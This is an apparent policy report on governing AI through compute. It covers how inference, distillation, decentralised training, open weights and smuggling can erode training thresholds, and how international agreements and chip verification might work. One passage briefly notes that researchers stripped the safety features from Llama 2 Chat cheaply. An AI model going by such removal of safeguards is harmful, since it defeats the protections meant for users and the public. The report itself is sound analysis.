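Developers can also improve a trained model's answers through inference scaling, which means letting the model work for longer, for example by reasoning through a problem in steps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times more compute on training. If the exchange also works in reverse, ten times more inference compute could make up for a training run at least ten times smaller. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

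The practice is already common in "reasoning" models. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing legal compute threshold depends on training, and none imposes a duty based on inference.

Inference can replace training only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more compute might waste most of it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring. This argument is convincing for a company serving millions of users, but less convincing for a crime that needs only a few good answers from a model, which a handful of chips could supply.

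Lawmakers could adapt the thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes keeping the limit of 10²⁶ for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a score based on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Both proposals could work in principle, but inference compute is harder to measure than training compute because the same model may use very different amounts on a simple question and a difficult one. Measuring it would also be more intrusive, since cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers were computing, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out.

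Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is another way to build a capable model with a small training run. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. At the same ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every general threshold now in law. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and do many more things.

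Someone still has to train the teacher model first, so a threshold can cover the original even if it misses the copies. The original developer can also restrict who uses the teacher. Distillation mostly helps followers, and is one reason they may catch up faster than the threefold estimate implies.

### Training across many sites

Frontier clusters are easy to find only while their chips are in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer splits the work between several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many contributors lend hardware over the internet.

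Distributed training does little to hide a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Each site would average over 800 megawatts, nearly three times what Colossus drew in March 2025, so satellites and power companies would almost certainly detect them. A badly drafted rule could still fail to cover such a run. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, counted only the chips in a single data centre. A law could avoid this by counting the chips at all the sites used for a run.

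Decentralised training is more awkward for regulators. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections by contributors who were free to join and leave. Each contributor trained a copy of the model for 30 steps, then shared only the most important changes, compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 per cent against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3.

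The formula from the previous section (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B, a twentieth of the EU threshold. Each contributor needed at least eight B200s, expensive data-centre chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, so these were not hobbyists. This hardware requirement supports the claim by Kryś and colleagues that export controls remain relevant to decentralised training.

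Training on consumer hardware has not got as far. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The run achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster. It used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, almost 400 times less than the EU threshold.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralised training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen in the 2020s because the projects would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware.

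Decentralized training is much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier. If its compute grows 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the spring of 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from very small runs, but volunteers have pooled that much computing power before. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If a model trained by hundreds of strangers passed the threshold, regulators would have to decide who counts as its developer.

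Some sceptics think this problem defeats compute governance altogether. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls his view the strongest sceptical position and warns that the detectability of frontier training could erode within a decade. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that frontier runs will stay visible until at least 2030. Mueller's objection is already serious for smaller runs, because no single operator can switch them off. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled group might evade the traffic checks, however, and both measures would reach further into ordinary computing.

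### Open weights, smuggled chips and China's own production

If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training it. Safety features then offer little protection. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. They also note that a nuclear bomb design is useless without the nuclear material, whereas model weights let their holder skip training, the most expensive step.

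A control on training therefore keeps a capability exclusive only until a comparable open-weight model appears, which can happen quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months, and with less training compute, as Epoch AI notes. Decentralised projects are much slower. Covenant-72B, for example, appeared more than two and a half years after the Meta model it roughly matched.

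Ho and colleagues offer a way to convert gaps in capability into time. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, and in late 2025 the top ten were within about 0.2 points of each other, a gap of about four months. If any company close behind the leader had published its model's weights, the leader's capabilities would have been publicly available within about that time. Compute controls do not directly affect the decision to publish weights, so a government that wanted more time would have to restrict the release itself.

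Smuggling also weakens controls by putting chips where the authorities cannot exclude anyone from using them. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, as Barnett points out, so financial and supply-chain checks can miss them, and their total number has to be inferred. It is easier to calculate how many a large training run would need. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. Once efficiency has improved tenfold, 3,200 would be enough for the same capability. A leak that is too small for frontier training this year could therefore support the same capability in a year or two. Tighter enforcement is still worthwhile because chips also limit how often a developer can experiment and how many users it can serve.

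China does not need smuggled chips for a single run of this size, since Pilz and colleagues found the equivalent of 110,000 H100s there, about an eighth of the American total. The controls can limit how many large runs Chinese companies carry out and how widely they deploy the results. All else being equal, efficiency gains of three times a year would make up for this nearly eightfold disadvantage in about 22 months, and gains of ten times a year would do so in about 11. American developers would have moved ahead again by then, so the controls might preserve a lead without preventing China from reaching any particular capability.

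The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Sastry and colleagues expected companies without the best chips to use larger numbers of weaker ones and eventually help create a supply chain free of American technology. Barnett thinks it will be easier to keep chip production concentrated than to keep control of chips already sold, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. I would not assume China needs decades to produce adequate chips, because it can follow methods others have proved.

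 Matching the leading manufacturers would be much harder.

### Privacy, secrecy and concentrated power

Even controls that work can be intrusive. Records of computing can reveal what people and companies are doing, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring could threaten privacy and civil liberties. Their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing. In 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. In early 2024, renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million, so a rule covering only runs of that size or larger was unlikely to affect any private individual.

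This safeguard conflicts with lowering thresholds as algorithms improve. If regulators lower a threshold tenfold to keep covering the same capability, the cost of renting enough compute to reach it also falls tenfold, to $10 million at those prices, and cheaper hardware will reduce it further. The rules could then cover university laboratories and small companies. A government has to choose between monitoring more people and leaving some capabilities uncovered.

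A high threshold does not protect the commercial secrets of frontier developers. Sastry and colleagues propose technology that would let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspectors have developed "information barriers" on a similar principle, to confirm facts about a warhead without exposing its design. The equivalent for AI still needs research. Until it exists, companies have to trust the regulator with more information than it needs.

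Concentration of power is the hardest objection to answer, particularly for countries that depend on foreign suppliers. Companies may capture the regulator, and governments may use control over compute against their opponents. The effects can spread widely. In 2026, the US government required a licence before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. The order covered models, but a supplier of rented chips could face a similar one.

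Sastry and colleagues recommend appeals to the courts, public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers and independent inspectors within the regulator. These safeguards are all domestic, and some proposals for making control more reliable would make other countries more dependent. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in large, traceable data centres. A small country could still run its hospitals' AI systems that way, but it would not own the machines. Kryś and colleagues say that decentralised training, which regulators regard as a loophole, could help check concentrated power.

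### What a delay can achieve

Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability becomes available and who has access to it, but not whether it becomes available at all. A delay of a few months is enough for some purposes. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give the software's makers time to fix them before similar models spread. Governments can test a frontier model before its release and prepare hospitals or banks for new kinds of attack. The delay helps only if companies and governments use it well, and repairs that take years, such as replacing old equipment in power stations, cannot be completed within a four-month lead.

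Other uses of compute do not depend on delay. Governments can still use a reporting threshold to learn who is training the largest models, if officials keep it up to date. Public computing for scientists is valuable even if everyone else has more. Export controls designed to preserve a military or commercial lead depend partly on delay, because the government has to keep renewing the advantage as rivals catch up.

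Control over chips cannot by itself permanently keep a dangerous capability from every state and criminal group. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, along with the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted every copy of such a model. He argues that governments should prevent these models from being trained, and that holding back AI progress for more than a few months would probably mean restricting research as well as hardware. One method he discusses is tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

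## What would an international agreement on compute contain, and could it be verified?

No international agreement limits the computing power that developers use for AI, or requires anyone to declare it. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, from a shared register of large clusters to a treaty that would deny AI chips to states that refuse inspection. The more ambitious proposals depend on verification, the methods parties use to check that others comply.

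### A register of large clusters

The least demanding proposal would only require members to share information. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests that the G7 countries help found a consortium to run a Global Compute Registry. Anyone with a large cluster in a member state would report its location, its capacity and any later change of ownership. Owners who rented out computing power would also verify each customer's identity and report the kind of work the customer was doing, such as training a general-purpose model.

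The registry would publish the world total every year with a forecast of its growth. The consortium would also study how compute is distributed across regions and industries, which would give countries with very little an official measure of their shortage. CFG wants membership open to all because it thinks coordinated action is impossible without countries such as China. CFG gives no minimum size for a "large" cluster and does not say which members could see individual entries.

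A foreign ministry would gain most from the totals. Compulsory reports would cover member states much more completely than the list by Pilz and colleagues that diplomats now rely on, but would reveal little about countries that stayed out. A ministry whose country hosts foreign-owned data centres might also learn who uses them, if the consortium shared that information with host governments.

CFG's precedent for reporting clusters is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would therefore have to restore a domestic reporting requirement before it could share the information with anyone else.

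AI developers could also report in a common format. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, recommends shared forms for incident reports and model documentation, and common testing methods. States would adopt these voluntarily through the ITU, the OECD and the network of government institutes that test AI. A ministry without its own laboratory could then tell whether incidents reported in different countries were similar.

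### Four arrangements built around chips

Other proposals would restrict what states and companies may do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) analyses four arrangements that all use access to AI chips as an incentive to join. One is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and another on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

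| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Role of compute | Inducement to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Individual states and the developers they regulate | Developers report large training runs, protect models from theft and share safety tests; later they may need approval to train or release a model | A threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP determines whom the rules cover | Developers that comply may buy chips in large numbers |
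| International AI Agency, an "IAEA for AI" | Probably US allies, without China | States adopt common safety standards and let the agency monitor large projects | The agency checks the largest data centres | Assurance that others follow the same rules, help with skills and infrastructure, and access to chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement, an "NPT for AI" | Chip-producing states, then importers that meet the agency's standards | Members track advanced chips and refuse to export large quantities to states that fall short | Chips are the controlled goods | Continued imports of the newest chips |
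| US-led allied partnership | The United States, close allies, and Western AI and chip companies | Members share the cost and accept strict security | A shared cluster carries out frontier training | Access to models that few members could afford to build |

Under domestic regulation, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a frontier training run is acceptably safe, before starting the run. Builders of nuclear power stations already do something similar. Eventually, a regulator might also have to approve the run before it starts, as regulators do for rocket launches. Belfield wants governments to act this early because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

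The proposed agency would check that other governments were not undercutting these rules. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with their practices, and would try out data-centre inspections only at the end of a five-stage process. Trager and colleagues suggest a lighter alternative, modelled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. Their organisation would certify a country's regulations instead of monitoring individual projects. It would see fewer commercial secrets, but it might certify a state with good laws that it did not enforce.

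A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency a sanction against states that do not meet the standards. Belfield proposes restricting large shipments of advanced chips to those states, just as the NPT limits the nuclear material that can be exported to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively, because companies there control the supply chain. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards.

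Belfield thinks the threat would be effective because buyers cannot usefully stockpile chips. New generations appear so quickly that a company cut off from them soon falls behind. This argument is good for companies at the frontier but weaker for a government that would be satisfied with last year's capabilities, since better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach them.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could look like an unfair division between states that are allowed a technology and states that are not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access. China might see the agreement as hostile, although in principle it would offer China a way to regain access to chips that existing controls deny it.

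The allied partnership is the most expensive of the four. Belfield describes a possible training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Participating countries would use the finished model through a central API, or licensed organisations in each country would hold and guard copies of it.

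Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. In Belfield's judgement, the partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The favourable rankings assume that allies would have real influence, yet Belfield expects the United States to make most of the decisions, as it does in the F-35 fighter programme. Allies could threaten to take their chipmaking equipment and talent into a project without the Americans, but those in East Asia would hesitate because they rely on the United States for defence.

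Belfield finished the paper in September 2024, and governments have since dismantled some of what it was meant to build on, including the American reporting order. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the 2025 AI summit replaced "safety" with "action". He was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, and recalls that states at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution.

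### A narrow treaty and a joint laboratory

Stauffacher tries to make a treaty more acceptable by limiting what it covers. Its binding core would cover only two dangers: that people lose control of frontier systems, and that someone uses advanced AI to cause harm through biology, cyberattacks or military force. States would keep full discretion over matters such as data, online content and industrial policy. They would negotiate the core at the Global Dialogue, so every UN member could join. To encourage them to join, the treaty would offer help with access to AI, on the model of the NPT, which promised states peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting restrictions.

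Stauffacher's main precedent is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left other banks to national regulators. Officials decide which banks face the stricter standards by combining size with a judgement about, for example, how easily another bank could replace them. The equivalent criteria for AI would be a training run of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP combined with demonstrated capability "well beyond the prior state of the art".

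The two-part test would leave gaps. A developer cannot demonstrate a model's capabilities before training it, so the test could govern release but not whether a training run should go ahead. To govern training runs in advance, the treaty would need a duty based on compute alone. A second developer that matched an existing dangerous model might also fall outside the core, because its model would not be well beyond the state of the art.

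Stauffacher would have the UN's Scientific Panel review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Algorithms improve so quickly that a review every few years would be too slow. The Panel would also need a broader mandate, since it is not currently allowed to prescribe policy.

The paper defines the risks more precisely than the duties. Stauffacher takes the list of risks from a study by the Strategic Foresight Group, and ICT4Peace's announcement of that study, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, suggests what the duties might be. The study found that the United States, China, India, Brazil and others were increasingly adopting complementary safeguards, including tests before deployment, protection of model weights and incident reports. It proposes a global compact based on minimum safeguards, without a central regulator. Similar national policies would make a compact easier to negotiate,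 but a government can drop a domestic policy much more easily than a treaty obligation.

The study also argues that countries without frontier developers have leverage through their markets, public procurement and energy supplies. For instance, a group of importing states could refuse to buy models that had not passed agreed tests. They would not need to control any chips, but they would have to be willing to go without those models.

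Some middle powers could instead build frontier AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo from seven research institutes in Canada and Europe, proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool their computing infrastructure, researchers and data to gain independence from American and Chinese systems. Its summary cites over €20 billion of planned European computing projects and the fact that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the middle powers' strength, since it includes people who have already moved to California.

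The project is plausible but late. The machines that Pilz and colleagues found in the European Union in early 2025 were equivalent to 50,000 H100s, and a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s. New facilities would help, but most of their chips would probably still come from American companies. The blueprint is an agreement to build something, so inspectors would have no limit to verify. But if its members succeeded, any later treaty would have to cover another frontier developer.

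### How inspectors could check

Verification would begin with each state declaring its large data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors would compare these declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Belfield proposes a registry that would use unique identifiers to track every advanced chip from factory to destruction. Sellers and resellers would report each transfer. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give companies a reason to investigate their customers.

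Belfield suggests the registry could start with reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover a large share of new chips, since TSMC manufactures for several designers. But the list includes no Chinese manufacturer, so it would not be enough for a treaty with China. Millions of chips would also already be in use when the registry began, and smugglers may have moved some of them without leaving records.

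Next, governments could look for large undeclared sites. They can do this without the other side's permission, using what arms-control negotiators call national technical means. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union monitored arms agreements with satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence. An analyst looking for an AI cluster would combine satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and substations with any available data on electricity use.

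How well satellite detection works depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 32,000 H100s needs about 40 megawatts before cooling, so it is difficult to hide, though it may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary data centre. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a 4-megawatt cluster could reach the same capability and fit inside an existing factory or office complex. Satellites are therefore much better at finding the next frontier project than a group reproducing an older one.

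Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. They would not have to examine every chip, because a random sample can reveal a large diversion. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them, or 3.2 per cent. Inspectors who checked 100 chips would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the diversion. If the country had moved only 3,200 chips, their chance would fall to 27 per cent, and they would need to check about 935 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that operators cannot fake a chip's identity or move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, and it does not apply to chips that were never registered.

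Governments and companies may still refuse to admit inspectors. Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen racks, to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment on the chips.

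The hardest task is to establish what the chips have been used for. In one proposal, by Shavit, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip with spare capacity answers on time, so a late reply suggests that the chip is busy. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, but can compare the results with the operator's declaration. If most chips in a cluster declared idle were busy for weeks, the auditor would have grounds for an inspection.

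A busy chip might be training a new model or answering customers' questions, which is called inference. Network traffic can help inspectors tell the two apart, but the difference is less clear when a model is trained by generating and grading its own answers, because much of that training is also inference. To confirm that a run matched its declaration, inspectors would need stronger evidence. They could, for example, repeat a short part of the run on a computer they trusted and compare the results.

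Chips could also enforce an agreement directly. Under remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed. This would make stolen chips much less useful. It would also let whoever issued the certificates shut down a foreign country's hospitals along with its AI laboratories. Few importing states would therefore accept remote enforcement unless they shared control of it.

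The methods are at very different stages. The table combines Belfield's description from 2024 with the later developments in chip tracking.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing company documents with conduct | Whether developers keep published commitments | Possible now, where companies publish enough |
| Satellites and intelligence | Large undeclared sites | In use for arms control since the 1970s; cannot show what chips compute |
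| Chip registry | Who last held a missing chip | Needs new laws and company cooperation more than new technology |
| On-site inspection | Missing or altered chips | Routine at nuclear sites; still a proposal for AI data centres |
| Timed location checks | Whether a chip is near where its owner says | NVIDIA has tracking software, but its resistance to a determined cheat is unproven |
| Remote checks on use | Whether a chip is busy | Needs trials |
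| Remote shut-off and shared control | Nothing in itself; prevents unauthorised use | Needs research and new chip designs |

Belfield gives no dates for the last two methods, and says that building the institutions could take years or decades. As a rough comparison, the IAEA was founded in 1957, and states agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections only about thirteen years later. An AI agency founded in 2027 that developed at the same pace would reach that stage in about 2040. Some checks could start much sooner, but a treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on declarations, intelligence and visits. New security features would appear only in later generations of chips, so inspectors would have to monitor older chips by other means.

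### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Enriched uranium and advanced AI chips are both difficult to make, and large-scale use of either requires conspicuous industrial sites. The chip supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. This concentration is a good reason to think exporting states could control the chip supply.

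Critics object that AI is software, so inspectors can't check it the way they check a stock of uranium. Belfield replies that inspectors would monitor the training run, which needs expensive hardware and an enormous amount of power. This reply is convincing for training but not for the finished model, which someone can copy to another country in minutes, whereas a state that wants more enriched uranium has to produce or obtain it.

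Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for uranium than for chips. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. An H100 chip used to design medicines is physically identical to one used to design a cyberattack. Commercial data centres may also do military work. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. A government that uses a commercial data centre for military work is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

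Chips also go out of date, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Rapid turnover gives suppliers continuing influence, since customers have to keep returning for new chips. But it complicates the rules, because the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Negotiators would have to keep revising a limit that their predecessors had agreed with difficulty. Limits on uranium don't have this problem, since the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, and that amount doesn't fall each year.

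AI inspectors would also learn more from watching a frontier training run than nuclear inspectors learn from watching a power station. The details of the run may be a company's most valuable secret, and a cluster that serves the public processes private conversations. An inspection system that exposed either could help competitors or spies, and might even spread the dangerous techniques it was meant to contain.

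The politics were different too. Belfield notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA, but accepts that scientists do not yet agree about future AI risks as they did about nuclear risks in 1957. Tests of frontier models might supply the evidence needed for such agreement. Chesterman doubts that evidence is enough, because major international institutions have usually followed disasters, as the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments sometimes act sooner, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. Chesterman also notes signs in mid-2026 that fears about cybersecurity following the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model were beginning to change attitudes.

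According to Stauffacher, many governments in the global South think nuclear states never properly delivered the peaceful technology they promised as part of the nuclear bargain. These governments would have reason to demand access to AI before accepting restrictions under a similar agreement on AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Most of these proposals would achieve little without the United States and China, which host 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Belfield expects an international agency to start without China because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk directly about AI.

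The dialogue between the US and China began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials met in September, alongside trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes their exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". This is standard diplomatic language and reveals little about what they discussed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

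President Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said it would cover risks and benefits, and announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was scheduled "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on chips, training runs or data centres.

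Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before travelling to China in November that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each government alert the other to serious incidents. The two governments could do all of this without revealing how much computing power they have.

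The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at others to "major" military actions or operations, so the scope is unclear. Xi's reported position was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted him as saying the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

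VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would not help, because an attack authorised by a machine could use the same hardware as one authorised by an officer.

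The two governments have left hardware to competition. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said "we have to watch it". Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new chip controls to strain relations.

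China has little reason to accept an international compute limit that would preserve an American lead, even though a draft of its own AI law used a compute threshold, as Belfield notes. It may also have less interest in Belfield's main inducement, an offer of American chips. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry improves, the offer will be worth less in any negotiation.

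As a modest next step, each side could notify the other of very large training runs and share edited safety assessments. Belfield suggests this for an allied project and its adversaries because it could ease fears of a surprise attack without revealing technical secrets. In *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, the Polish news channel TVN24 reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, but it gives no details.

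At the same press conference, Trump said he would prohibit American companies from building data centres outside the United States, though he admitted he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. He also suggested that exports of advanced chips had been "destructive" for the country. If he followed through, the United States would have much less to offer other states in return for joining an agreement.

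## What can be shared, and what would each option cost and achieve?

Even if American chip exports shrank, governments and companies would have other things to share. Dennis and colleagues divide the options into resources for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

A country's goal determines which of these it should ask for. If the goal is economic growth, access and money are usually enough. A clinic can use AI to read X-rays without owning the model. Money is more flexible, since the clinic may need electricity more than software. Technological self-determination requires resources, because a country that only uses finished systems has little say in how they work or how long it can use them. Money can help here only if someone will sell the country the resources it needs. Dennis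 and colleagues note that a share of the profits may not give a country any part in AI development.

A leading AI state with geopolitical aims will usually prefer to share access to its own companies' products, which wins customers and diplomatic support without helping anyone build a rival. The sums have been small so far, with the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorising nearly $8 million in financing from January 2020 to September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. Sharing might also ease a technological race, since a state that trusts a promise of future profits has less reason to rush into risky development. But Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could intensify the race by bringing a lagging state close enough to the leader to think it could win.

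### Four ways to supply computing power

Computing power is attractive to share because almost any AI project can use it. For example, 1,000 H100s could train a model like Covenant-72B in about two weeks. A country could install these chips in a national data centre, share them with its neighbours, rent them through the cloud, or join other countries to buy chips or cloud time in bulk.

| Option | Power | Staff | Data rules | Network delay |
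|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data centre | About 1.25 megawatts for the servers, plus cooling, with no interruptions | Engineers on call day and night, and people to help users | Data can stay in the country | Lowest for domestic users |
| Regional shared cluster | The same, but only at the host site | One operating team, with user support in each country | Members must agree which data may cross borders and whose law applies | About 20 milliseconds for a round trip to a site 2,000 kilometres away |
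| Rented cloud time | No new supply | No hardware team, but people who can run jobs and control spending | Data often go abroad | At least 63 milliseconds for a round trip between Nairobi and Frankfurt |
| Pooled purchasing | Depends on whether the pool buys chips or cloud time | Central buyers and lawyers, with technical staff in each country | The pool can negotiate common privacy terms, but national laws still apply | Depends on where the supplier's machines are |

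The delays in the table are physical minimums, and real cables take longer routes. Even so, someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice an extra tenth of a second. Delay matters more for live speech or for controlling machinery. For training, moving the data is often the bigger problem. Sending 10 terabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes more than nine days. Distance alone is therefore a poor reason to build a national data centre, although a legal ban on sending patient records abroad may be a good reason.

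A national data centre gives a government the most control and can cost less than renting in the long run. The hardware in Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, so 1,000 chips would cost $35 million at the same rate, though a small buyer would probably pay more. Electricity for the servers would add about $1.1 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Reliability and staffing are harder problems than price. A power cut can destroy all the work a training run has done since it last saved its progress, and keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave.

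For *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about public computing schemes on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They warn that coordinating large public projects and choosing the right hardware for them are both difficult. They also found that most existing schemes mainly serve researchers. A government that wanted its data centre to help hospitals and small businesses would have to plan for users who have never run a job on a supercomputer.

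A regional cluster is most useful for heavy work that a country does only occasionally. If ten countries each bought 100 chips, each would need about 20 weeks for the training run that takes two weeks on 1,000 chips. If they pooled their chips, each could use all 1,000 for five weeks a year. A tax office's chatbot needs a little computing power all the time, so it gains less from sharing. European countries have let researchers use one another's supercomputers through a common partnership since 2010, but they already had institutions that could settle disputes. Countries without such institutions would have to negotiate who hosts the machine, who pays when a member falls behind, and who goes first when two members want it in the same week.

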